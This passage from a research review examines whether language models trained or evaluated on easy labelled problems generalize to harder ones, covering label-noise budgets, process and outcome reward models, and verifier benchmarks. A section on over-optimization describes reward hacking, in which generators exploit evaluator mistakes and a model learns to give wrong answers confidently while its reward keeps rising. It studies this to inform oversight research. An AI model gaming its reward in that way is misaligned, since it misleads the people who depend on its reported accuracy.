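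Ding and colleagues criticized the 2024 study for having so few difficulty levels. With the loss-based measure, for example, "easy" questions fall below the 30th percentile and "hard" ones above the 70th. Each group covers a wide range, so the average can hide a failure on the hardest questions. With ten bins, researchers can compare the easiest and hardest questions directly.

The amount of training differs even more. Examples in a prompt leave the model's weights unchanged, and the QLoRA runs generally made only 12 updates to a small set of added weights. Kordi and colleagues updated all of the model's weights and went through the training questions five times. Heavier training can make a model specialize in one kind of question and lose earlier abilities. This is probably why so many of their models scored below zero-shot, although nobody has tested this by varying only the amount of training.

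A better experiment would split every bin in half, train on one half and test on the other. This would fill in the diagonal, where training and test difficulty match, and provide a ceiling at each level. Researchers could run it on the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, with both prompting and fine-tuning, and report raw scores alongside the ratio. MMLU-Pro has enough questions for this, with about 600 in each half of a bin.

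### What both studies support

Labels from somewhat easier problems can be nearly as useful as labels from the problems of interest. Hase and colleagues' results support this for base models, most precisely on ARC. For instruction-tuned models, the gains between neighboring difficulty bins are consistent with it. The benefit shrinks as the difficulty gap grows, and Kordi and colleagues note that their results agree with the earlier study on this.

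The 2024 results don't establish that easy labels are enough for targets of any difficulty, because recovery was already falling at the widest gap in difficulty between training and test questions, and the estimates were imprecise. The 2025 results show that fine-tuning a capable model on a narrow band of easy questions can make it worse at hard ones. But the researchers didn't measure how much of the performance achievable with hard labels easy labels recover, so the results don't establish that this share is small.

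A laboratory with reliable labels for school exercises can use these results most safely by increasing the difficulty gradually. It could train on the hardest problems that its staff can still label well, then test the model on the next level up before relying on it there. It should also compare the trained model with the original, since SGR can be high even when training has made the model worse.

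### Solving the hard problem but failing the easy one

Easy-to-hard generalization is easier to trust if models, like people, can solve a simpler version of any problem they can solve. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, tested this with pairs of questions. An easy question might ask how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. Solving the hard question always takes every step of the easy one plus at least one more.

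They built 732 such pairs in mathematics, programming and instruction following. The easy questions came from existing benchmarks, GPT-4 drafted the harder versions, and human annotators chose and corrected the drafts. The researchers then estimated each model's probability of answering each question correctly and combined these into a consistency score:

Consistency = Σ P(easy) × P(hard) / Σ P(hard)

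The consistency score is the probability that a model answers the easy question in a pair correctly, given that it has answered the hard one correctly. It equals the sum over all pairs of the model's success probability on the easy question times its success probability on the hard one, divided by the sum of its success probabilities on the hard questions. If the easy and hard probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 in one pair and 0.5 and 0.2 in another, the score for those two pairs is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 82 percent.

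GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency score, 92.2 percent. Llama-2-70b's chat version scored 83.7 percent on the mathematics pairs, so when it solved a harder problem, it would still fail the easier version about one time in six. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the failure rate was 42 percent. Stronger models were generally more consistent, with some exceptions. These are all early models, and much of the inconsistency arises because a model that gets an easy question right only 90 percent of the time will sometimes fail it after solving the hard one. Some errors weren't random, however, and GPT-4 sometimes misread an easy question or used irrelevant information in it.

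Yang and colleagues also found that hard training data improved consistency more than easy data did, both in fine-tuning and as examples in a prompt. This finding addresses a different question from easy-to-hard generalization, because consistency measures success on easy questions among the cases where the model can do the hard ones, whereas SGR measures success on hard questions. A hard problem in this dataset also contains all the steps of its easy version plus an extra one, so only training on hard problems gives practice in every step.

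The result conflicts somewhat with Kordi and colleagues' finding that training on the hardest questions in BIG-Bench Hard made models worse at easy ones. The difference may arise because hard questions in that benchmark don't necessarily contain the steps of easier ones. They may be hard for unrelated reasons, so training on either kind wouldn't necessarily help with the other.

### Reasoning models

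Neither of the main studies tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but two other studies offer related evidence. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) divides the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, into four tiers of difficulty and examines how fine-tuning affects models' performance in each. Moving from the easy tier to the medium one required a model to adopt the reasoning style of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. If a change of style is enough to reach the next tier, the training probably draws on mathematics the model already knows. But the requirements differed from tier to tier, so a model that advances one tier won't necessarily advance another.

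*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports reinforcement learning experiments on small models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using GSM8K and MATH. Training only on the lower-difficulty problems matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset at every level of difficulty, and took about 45 percent as many training steps. Measured by a ratio like SGR, this is close to complete recovery. But training on the full dataset didn't reliably improve accuracy on the hardest problems, so matching it there meant little improvement over the models' performance before training.

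## Clean easy labels against noisy hard labels on a fixed budget

Most of the comparisons so far gave both sides the same number of labels and treated all of them as correct. On a fixed budget, a laboratory gets fewer labels for hard problems, and those labels are less accurate. Suppose it has $400, and labeling an answer right or wrong costs $1 for a school exercise and $2 for a college problem. It can buy 400 labels for exercises, nearly all of them accurate, or 200 for college problems, with more mistakes among them. The exercises could be the better purchase even if each one teaches the model less about college problems.

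### Two tests of the trade-off

Hase and colleagues tested the price and accuracy of labels separately. To test price, they trained linear classifiers on the activations of Llama-2-70b, using between 10 and 320 labeled questions, and assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. They therefore compared a classifier trained on 40 easy questions with one trained on 20 hard questions. In most of these comparisons, easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard test questions, but in some, hard labels did.

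To test the effect of label accuracy, the researchers added errors to the labels of MMLU's science and mathematics questions, making them twice as common on college questions as on high-school ones. Easy labels were the better choice once 10 percent of them and 20 percent of the hard labels were wrong. At lower error rates, easy labels had no clear advantage.

The two-to-one ratios for cost and error are guesses. Hase and colleagues support the cost ratio with the 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college questions in their MMLU data, but question counts don't measure what a label costs. For the error ratio, they cite estimates that experts answer 89.8 percent of MMLU questions and at most 72 percent of GPQA's graduate-level questions correctly. Those figures imply error rates of about 10 percent and at least 28 percent, a ratio closer to three to one. Both tests may therefore have favored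 the hard labels. Hard labels are also often both more expensive and less accurate, and neither test combined the two disadvantages.

### A break-even calculation

Some simple arithmetic shows how price and accuracy combine. Suppose each label is a yes/no verdict that is wrong with probability p, at random. A model with true error rate e disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, so on average:

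Disagreement = e(1 − p) + p(1 − e) = p + (1 − 2p)e

If a random 20 percent of the labels are wrong, a model with a true error rate of 10 percent disagrees with 26 percent of the labels, and a model with a true error rate of 30 percent disagrees with 38 percent. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that random errors preserve the expected ranking of candidate models, so choosing the model that best fits the noisy labels still works.

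But the gap between the two models has shrunk from 20 points to 12, which is 1 − 2p = 0.6 times its original size. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a classical bound in which the number of labels needed also grows as 1/(1 − 2p)².

A label with a 10 percent chance of error is therefore worth 0.8², or 0.64, of a clean label of the same kind, and one with a 20 percent chance is worth 0.6², or 0.36. If easy and hard problems were equally informative, one easy label with the lower error rate would be worth 0.64/0.36, or 1.78, hard labels with the higher rate. If easy labels also cost half as much, a dollar spent on them would buy 3.56 times as much information as a dollar spent on hard labels.

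Easy problems are usually less informative about the hard task, so let v be the value of a clean easy label as a fraction of a clean hard one. The laboratory's $400 buys easy labels worth 400 × 0.64 × v, or 256v, clean hard labels. The same money buys hard labels worth 200 × 0.36, or 72. Easy labels win unless v is below 72/256, which is about 28 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the error rates:

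| Errors in easy and hard labels | Break-even v at equal prices | Break-even v at half price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 79% | 40% |
| 10% and 20% | 56% | 28% |
| 20% and 40% | 11% | 6% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured v. SGR can't replace it, because SGR compares accuracies and v is an exchange rate between numbers of labels. If more labels no longer raise accuracy, SGR may be near 100 percent whatever v is.

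The calculation also assumes yes/no labels. On a four-option question with errors spread evenly over the wrong options, 1 − 2p becomes 1 − 4p/3, and the advantage of 1.78 falls to about 1.4. The formula doesn't apply to free-form answers. Under it, yes/no labels are worthless when half are wrong, but when Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with half the answers wrong, it lost only a little over 3 percent accuracy on one benchmark (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). The correct answers still rewarded correct solutions, and the wrong ones didn't consistently reward any alternative.

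The most doubtful assumption is that v stays constant, so that the four-hundredth easy label is worth as much as the first. More labels average out random errors, but they don't remove the difference between school exercises and college problems. If a model trained on exercises levels off at 80 percent on the college problems, another million exercises won't take it to 85, while a large enough set of hard labels with random errors might. Small budgets therefore favor easy labels more than large ones do, and Hase and colleagues' price test stopped at 320 questions. Over a wide enough difficulty gap, v can even be negative, in which case easy labels aren't worth buying at any price. Kordi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on distant difficulty levels sometimes left models worse than before.

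### Errors that do not average out

The calculation treats the errors in hard labels as random, but people's mistakes tend to be systematic. Suppose labelers get the same 20 percent of college problems wrong because they all misapply one formula. A model that learns to misapply the formula in the same way will match every label, while a model that solves every problem correctly will match only 80 percent of them. Training therefore reinforces the mistake, and adding more labels with the same error makes this effect stronger.

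Paying several people to label each problem doesn't fix this either. If three labelers are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 10.4 percent of the time. But if all three are wrong on the same problems, the vote is still wrong 20 percent of the time.

Real experts disagree in ways that simulated errors don't capture. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field answered 65 percent of GPQA's questions correctly, or 74 percent after correcting for mistakes identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields got 34 percent right with an average of over half an hour of web access per question, where random guessing would get 25 percent. In a simulation, the researcher knows which labels are wrong, but the experts' error rate on GPQA changes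 by nine points depending on whether the mistakes identified in retrospect are counted.

We can't tell from these averages whether the experts made the same mistakes. If the 35 percent of answers that were wrong were spread evenly over three wrong options, each would get about 12 percent of all answers, and a small panel would usually find the right one. But if most experts choose the same wrong option on a question, a larger panel would only become more confident in it. GPQA's questions were written to be hard to answer by searching the web, and some questions like that probably lead most experts to the same wrong option.

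Zhu and Kang measured how real human annotation errors affect RLVR. They found errors in 372 of 600 items (62 percent) from BIRD, a dataset for translating plain-language questions into database queries. They corrected these errors and trained five models on each version of the data. Models trained on the original labels were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

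Zhu and Kang also re-examined an earlier claim that RLVR works almost as well with entirely wrong answers. At least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers in that dataset were correct. After they removed these, training on the rest gave 8 to 10 percent lower accuracy than training on clean data. The wrong answers came from the same model they were training, and they think it was rewarded for mistakes it was already inclined to make. Replacing every answer with a random one also did harm, lowering accuracy below that of the untrained model, because averaging out the errors no longer left a correct signal.

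If errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model an unreliable checker with one probability of accepting a wrong answer and another of rejecting a right one, and adjust the rewards or updates accordingly. Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections on data in which half the answers were wrong, and it did no better than ordinary training. They argue that such methods fail because real errors depend on the question, so a single error rate doesn't describe them.

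Systematic errors in hard labels strengthen the case for easy labels, but easy labels can also mislead a model systematically. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that methods using clean easy labels did much worse on harder tasks where some other feature, such as a character's agreement with an answer, was more prominent to the model than truth. With a large budget, the choice depends on which bias is smaller, the one from labelers' shared mistakes on hard problems or the one from the model's failure to generalize fully from easy problems.

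### Wrong answers with mostly correct steps

The most direct comparison of noisy hard labels with clean easy ones favors the hard labels. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) took difficult math problems with worked solutions and used a language model to split each problem into two or three easier subproblems. They then replaced between 0 and 100 percent of the solutions in each set with wrong ones and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the results.

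Training on hard problems gave better results on all five test sets. Even with 90 percent of the final answers wrong, it beat training on subproblems with 10 percent wrong by about 11 points on MATH and by 16.9 points on a set of Chinese college-entrance questions. This appears to contradict the break-even calculation, under which labels that bad should be useless or worse.

The explanation is that each label was a whole worked solution, and a solution with a wrong final answer can still be mostly right. He and colleagues checked 60 incorrect solutions from each of several models and counted the steps that were illogical or irrelevant, excluding sound steps that used a wrong number from earlier. In GPT-4o-mini's solutions, 11.7 percent of the steps were bad, compared with 40 percent for one version of Cohere's Command-R model and 62.6 percent for another.

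These differences mattered more than the share of wrong answers. The student scored 44.8 percent on MATH after training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, 90 percent of which had wrong final answers. It scored 32.8 percent after training on solutions from the better Command-R version, 87.7 percent of which had wrong answers. Training on the worse version's solutions gave lower scores than training on the easy subproblems on four of the five tests, so hard labels lost their advantage once enough of the reasoning was bad.

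Several features of the experiment make it a poor guide to the laboratory's choice. The wrong solutions came from models that were probably stronger than the student, so the student could learn from their reasoning, whereas scalable oversight is concerned with labelers weaker than the model. If labelers supply only final answers, a wrong label also comes with no correct steps to learn from. The student had already trained on elementary and middle-school mathematics and the easier levels of MATH, which may have used up much of the benefit of easy labels. The experiment also didn't hold the budget fixed. There were 42,274 hard solutions and 67,328 subproblem solutions, but in a small sample the hard ones averaged 13 steps and the others six, so the hard set contained more reasoning.

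### Easy for people and easy for the model

Later work has tended to vary difficulty or label accuracy, but not both. Zhu and Kang varied accuracy. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, varied difficulty while keeping the labels correct and the number of problems fixed. They trained models with reinforcement learning on either the tenth of GSM8K's problems that a model solved most often or the tenth it solved least often. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 8 points on the test set from training on the easiest problems and 39 from training on the hardest.

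Their method trains the model by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt. In the break-even calculation, v is close to zero for such a problem, and a low price can't make up for that.

But these problems were hard only for the model. A careful adult can label even the hardest tenth of GSM8K's grade-school problems cheaply and accurately, so the result doesn't support buying unreliable labels. It suggests that a laboratory should look for problems that its staff can label well but its model still gets wrong.

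### Mixing cheap and accurate labels

A laboratory can also split its budget. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this with yes/no versions of language tasks. Accurate labels cost a notional $1 each, and cheap ones, from a small language model, cost $0.10. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones. These were the best results for each budget, averaged over three tasks:

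| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes. With a small budget, buying only cheap labels works best, because the money covers too few accurate ones to train on. With a large budget, buying only accurate labels works best. In between, a mixture does, because the model learns most of what it can from cheap labels before the money runs out. At $257, nine labels in ten were cheap, but slightly more than half of the money went on accurate ones. Cheap labels had to be very cheap to be worth much. Raising their price to $0.50 each lowered the best accuracy at $257 from 77 to 63 percent.

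Mallen and Belrose leave easy-to-hard generalization to future work. Their cheap labels were noisy answers to the same tasks, not clean answers to easier ones, so their regimes may not apply to easy-to-hard training. But He and colleagues found a similar, smaller benefit from mixing. Adding subproblems with 10 percent wrong answers to hard problems with 50 percent wrong answers raised average accuracy from 35.4 to 36.0 percent.

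More capable models needed fewer labels. On a yes/no version of MMLU, 256 accurate labels were enough to elicit most of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's knowledge, but they did not reliably do the same for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent with ten accurate labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, and Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which cheap labels were worth adding.

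If ten labels are enough, the price of each hardly matters, and a laboratory could pay a panel of specialists to spend days on every one. This weakens the economic argument for easy labels wherever experts can eventually determine the answer. Spending more doesn't help with open research questions, where the specialists' answer may still be a guess.

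## Reward models trained on easy mathematics problems

In 2024, Sun and colleagues used labels on easy problems to train an evaluator, whereas the experiments discussed so far mostly used them to train the model that answers the questions. They expected an evaluator trained on easy problems to remain useful on harder ones, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The laboratory could then label solutions to school exercises, train an evaluator on those labels, and have it score the model's attempts at research questions.

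The experiments used competition problems from MATH, with levels 1 to 3 treated as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Only the easy problems came with solutions and answers. The generators and evaluators were versions of Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The test set was MATH500, a representative sample of 500 problems. Judging from the reported percentages, 238 of these are easy and 262 are hard.

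### Labeled steps and three kinds of evaluator

The human labels came from PRM800K. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced this dataset, for which people judged about 800,000 individual steps in 75,000 solutions by a version of GPT-4. For most solutions, the labelers stopped at the first mistake. They also saw the correct final answer, which made their job easier than judging a solution to an unsolved problem. Sun and colleagues trained only on the labels for levels 1 to 3.

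They repeated the work with MetaMath, a set of solutions by ChatGPT. Its step labels, called Math-Shepherd, are generated automatically. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step gets a good rating if those attempts tend to reach the right answer.

The researchers trained an outcome reward model to judge whole solutions, a process reward model to judge steps, and a combined model on both kinds of label. On test sets where guessing would score 50 percent, the process model judged 80.4 percent of steps correctly but only 63.5 percent of whole solutions. The outcome model scored 64.3 percent on steps and 71.7 percent on solutions. The combined model scored 79.8 percent on steps, close to the process model, and 74.4 percent on solutions, higher than both other models. Combining the labels didn't clearly help with Math-Shepherd data, probably because its step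 labels already come from final answers.

Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels are especially valuable on hard problems because most attempts contain an error, so an evaluator learns little from a label that only marks a solution wrong and more from one that locates the error. They also tested their own process model, which was trained on all five levels, on 84 problems from the AMC, an American high-school contest, that were published after the model's pretraining data was collected. Choosing among 100 solutions to each problem, the model picked a correct one 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 49.1 percent for their outcome model and 32.8 percent for taking the most common answer.

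### Choosing among many solutions

The simplest use of an evaluator is best-of-n, in which the generator writes n solutions and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Majority voting ignores the evaluator and takes the most common final answer. Weighted voting combines the two by adding up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer:

Total for an answer = Σ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ), summed over the solutions that give that answer

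Here p₁ to pₖ are the evaluator's probabilities that each step of a solution is correct. Their product estimates the probability that the whole solution is free of mistakes.

Suppose one solution gives the answer 10, with step probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95, for a score of 0.81. Three other solutions give the answer 36, each with step probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, so each scores 0.225 and their total is 0.675. Majority voting picks 36 by three votes to one, while weighted voting picks 10. If one more solution gave the answer 36 with the same score, the total for 36 would rise to 0.90 and weighted voting would pick 36 too.

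Something similar happened with a real Level 5 problem, which asks how many meters long a hallway is if a robot takes 90 seconds to travel down it and 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer. The correct answer, 10, got 99 votes, and the wrong answer, 36, got 139. But the evaluator gave low scores to most of the solutions that mixed up the units. Weighted voting therefore chose 10, with a total score of 23.7 against 11.3 for 36.

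With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5 percent on MATH500 using weighted voting and about 46.5 percent using majority voting. On easy problems, weighted voting raised accuracy from 68.5 to 74.4 percent. These figures imply a rise from about 26 to 32 percent on the hard ones, or roughly 16 more problems solved. This is the paper's best evidence that an evaluator trained on easy problems can recognize good solutions to harder ones. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator also raised the larger generator's overall accuracy, to 50.7 percent, which is encouraging for efforts to supervise strong models with weaker ones.

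Best-of-n did much worse. It matched majority voting with the larger evaluator and scored 43 percent, below majority voting, with the smaller one. This can happen even if the evaluator is equally accurate at every difficulty level. Suppose it approves 95 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the generator solves an easy problem half the time, then out of 1,000 attempts the evaluator approves 475 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones. If the generator solves a hard problem 1 percent of the time, the evaluator approves about 10 correct solutions and 50 wrong ones. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of those 60, which may well be wrong. Weighted voting can still succeed if the 50 wrong solutions give many different answers, because the 10 correct ones all give the same answer.

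Neither method can find a correct answer that the generator never produces, and for many Level 5 problems, none of its attempts were correct. The evaluator helped most in algebra and precalculus and least in counting and probability.

### A test on programming problems

Sun and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a set of programming problems in three tiers: introductory, interview and competition. They trained an outcome reward model on introductory problems only and had it choose among 16 programs for each test problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every test.

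With the 34-billion-parameter models, accuracy on interview problems rose from 6.0 percent (18 of 300) for a single attempt to 10.7 percent (32 of 300). On competition problems, it rose from one in 100 to three in 100.

The paper also reports how often at least one of 16 programs was correct, so it is possible to estimate how often the evaluator picked a correct program when there was one. On introductory problems, it did so about 68 percent of the time, while a random choice would have been right about 43 percent of the time. On interview problems, the figures were 58 and 29 percent. The evaluator's advantage over chance was about as large on these harder problems as on the introductory ones it was trained on. Only eight competition problems had a correct program, too few for a useful estimate.

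### Reinforcement learning with the evaluator

Generating 1,024 solutions to every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also used the evaluator to train the generator. They mainly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that changes the generator in small steps. The evaluator alone determined the reward on hard problems, while the reward on easy problems also included an automatic check of the final answer.

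These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, which made one attempt at each problem:

| Data | Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| PRM800K | Then PPO on easy problems, answer check only | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| PRM800K | Then PPO on all problems with the evaluator | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
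| MetaMath | Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| MetaMath | Then PPO on easy problems, answer check only | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| MetaMath | Then PPO on all problems with the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The paper's abstract leads with the 34.0 percent, and Sun and colleagues point out that it beats the previous best for reinforcement learning, 33.0 percent, from a model trained on all five levels. The difference is five problems. More importantly, most of the improvement from reinforcement learning was on easy problems. With PRM800K, the evaluator-trained model solved 48 more problems than before, 41 of them easy and seven hard. With MetaMath, it solved 26 more, three of them hard.

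A score near 15 percent on 262 problems has a sampling error of about four points either way, so gains of 2.7 and 1.1 points could easily be noise. PPO on easy problems with no evaluator solved only two fewer hard problems than the full method on each dataset. These results show that easy labels can make a model much better at easy problems without making it worse at hard ones, but they are weak evidence that training with the evaluator helped the generator solve harder problems.

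Some of the overall gain may also come from a change in style. After PPO on PRM800K, the model broke its solutions into very short steps. When asked for the surface area in square inches of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot, it stated the volume formula, then the volume, then the side length, each on its own line. Its answer was still 6, the same as before training, but the correct answer is 864. The researchers think this large shift in style may explain why PPO worked so well on a weakly trained starting model.

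The evaluator still helped on hard problems when it only had to choose among the generator's answers, raising the same generator's accuracy from about 19 to 24 percent with PRM800K. PPO did even worse on hard problems with the true answers at every level than with the evaluator, scoring 10.7 percent with PRM800K and 13.4 percent with MetaMath, both below the starting model's score. The small model may have been unable to learn much from hard problems, whatever the source of the reward.

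### Do evaluators transfer better than generators?

Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do. They base this on weighted voting beating majority voting by a wider margin on harder problems. The margin is wider in relative terms, but for the 34-billion-parameter model, the gain in percentage points was about the same on easier and harder problems.

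The generators also transferred better than this conclusion suggests. When the researchers fine-tuned the 34-billion-parameter model on MetaMath, training on all levels gave 35.4 percent and training on easy problems gave 32.2 percent. This was the largest gap they found when each model made a single attempt after fine-tuning, and those scores cover all of MATH500. On the hard problems alone, the smaller model did slightly better without the full training set:

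| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Hard problems, PRM800K | Hard problems, MetaMath |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Easy only | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Hard only | 13.0% | 15.3% |

With so few hard problems solved, the order of these scores could be due to chance. Still, the easy-trained and hard-trained generators' scores differed by at most two problems on each dataset, so there was hardly any gap for an evaluator to close.

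A direct test of the premise would compare an evaluator trained on easy problems with one trained on all levels, do the same for generators, and then compare the two gaps. The reported results cover only evaluators trained on easy problems. They show that such an evaluator is useful on hard problems, but this could be because judging is easier than solving at every level. An evaluator might start out far ahead of the generator and still decline just as quickly as problems get harder.

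### Over-optimization

A learned reward is an imperfect measure of correctness, and a generator trained against it for long enough can learn to exploit its mistakes. The reward then keeps rising while true accuracy stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. Gao and colleagues studied it in 2022. Lightman and colleagues explain that the 2022 study used a large reward model in place of human judges because its experiments needed so much preference data.

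When an evaluator chooses the best of many solutions, a larger selection gives it more chances to score a wrong one too highly. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the generator can learn to produce the kind of wrong solution that the evaluator scores highly. If the evaluator wrongly approves one type of shortcut, the generator may go from using it in 1 percent of its attempts to nearly all of them. Weighted voting may then no longer help, because the wrong solutions may all give the same answer.

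This is a particular danger for evaluators trained on easy problems. Their training data includes few of the mistakes that occur only in advanced work, and without an answer key for the hard problems, the laboratory may not notice when accuracy on them starts to fall.

One of Sun and colleagues' experiments may show an evaluator's mistakes harming training. They trained the MetaMath model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a generator to prefer the better of two solutions. Using only easy questions, the model reached 16.0 percent on hard problems, the same as PPO's best result. When they added hard questions and relied on the evaluator to judge the solutions, the score fell to 10.7 percent, below the 14.9 percent from before reinforcement learning. But evaluator mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because adding hard questions with their true answers also lowered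 the score, to 12.2 percent.

The researchers chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels. Answers to hard problems therefore helped them avoid over-optimization, even though those answers weren't part of the reward. A laboratory working on unsolved problems could run that check only on problems it had already solved.

Later work shows that training on an unreliable reward can fail badly. *ScalePRM* (2025) examined a method that rewards a model for being certain of its own answers. The reward rose steadily throughout training, even though accuracy on three sets of competition problems collapsed after 150 steps as the model learned to give wrong answers confidently. That reward came from the model itself, not from a trained evaluator. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found reward hacking in some reinforcement learning runs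 that used language models to check mathematical answers.

### Process evaluators on olympiad problems

Levels 4 and 5 of MATH are only a little harder than Level 3. *ProcessBench*, released in December 2024, is a harder test. It contains 3,400 solutions in which human annotators marked the first error, if any. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. An evaluator has to find the first wrong step or confirm that there isn't one.

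An evaluator's score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. An evaluator that approves everything gets zero, and one that approves 90 percent of the correct solutions but finds the error in 30 percent of the flawed ones gets 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 45 percent.

The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, on ProcessBench, existing process reward models generally failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They often did worse than general language models asked to criticize each step, and worse than a process reward model fine-tuned on PRM800K. The latter comparison suggests that the quality of step labels matters as well as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems. But the evaluators differed in more than their training problems, so ProcessBench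 is not a controlled test of easy-to-hard generalization.

*ProcessBench* also found that a correct final answer becomes a less reliable sign of correct reasoning as problems get harder. Among solutions with the right answer, these shares contained a wrong step:

| Source of the problems | Right answer but flawed reasoning |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

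An outcome reward model learns from final answers. On GSM8K, a right answer almost always means a sound solution, but on Omni-MATH, a developer who labeled solutions by their answers would mark many flawed arguments as correct. This is an argument for training on easy problems. It is also a reason for caution about the earlier results, because the MATH500 scores count a right answer as a success however the model reached it.

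### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

The evaluators in the 2024 experiments were discriminative, meaning that they read a solution and output a score directly. A generative evaluator instead writes out a check of each step before giving a verdict. This lets it use more computation on a difficult solution and draw on its base model's mathematical reasoning.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built an evaluator of this kind, ThinkPRM, in *Process Reward Models That Think*. They had a reasoning model write step-by-step checks of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. They fine-tuned other reasoning models on these checks, which involved about 8,000 step labels. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench than discriminative evaluators trained on about 100 times as many labels.

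When the evaluators chose among solutions to 100 problems from MATH500, ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly on the harder problems, levels 3 to 5, where the discriminative model struggled. With so few problems at each level, this pattern is suggestive at best. On 200 Omni-MATH items from ProcessBench, ThinkPRM led a discriminative model of the same size by 15 points when it had more time to check its work.

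Fine-tuning on only 1,000 labeled examples probably didn't teach the evaluator much mathematics. Before fine-tuning, the reasoning models often repeated themselves, tried to solve the problem themselves or never gave a usable verdict. The smallest model's F1 score rose by more than 70 points, and much of that gain must have come from learning to complete the evaluation in the right format. Fine-tuning seems to have elicited ability the base model already had, which suggests that how hard a problem an evaluator can judge may depend more on its base model than on the difficulty of the problems it was trained on.

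Generative evaluators also have weaknesses. Khalifa and colleagues found that these evaluators' scores cluster near 0 and 1, which would make weighted voting close to a simple count of approved solutions. Once ThinkPRM marks a step as wrong, it also becomes more likely to reject later steps.

Step labels are still hard to replace. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that an evaluator trained on automatic substitutes for step labels scored very low on ProcessBench. The best overall score came from a model trained with large-scale step supervision.

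Some of the most accurate reasoning verifiers check whether a model's answer matches a reference answer. The one described in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) scored 99.3 percent, while a version without reasoning scored 82.7 percent. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that strong verifiers of this type matter more when answers are complicated expressions that are hard to compare. But these verifiers, like other automatic checks, need an answer key.

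*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier that judges whole proofs, which is closer to what the laboratory needs. The developers collected 17,503 contest problems, had mathematical experts score a sample of model-written proofs, and rewarded the verifier according to how close its scores were to the experts'. These labels were for hard problems, many of them from olympiads. ThinkPRM's labels also included hard problems, since they came from all levels of MATH. Reasoning verifiers may transfer well from easy labels, since their base models supply so much of the skill, but neither study tested this by withholding the hard labels.

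## Testing reward models under shifts of difficulty and domain

A reward model that scores solutions accurately may have learned to judge correctness, or just some feature that usually goes with correctness, such as a tidy layout. The two are almost impossible to tell apart on data like the model's training data, so researchers train the model on one set of examples, the source, and test it on a different set, the target.

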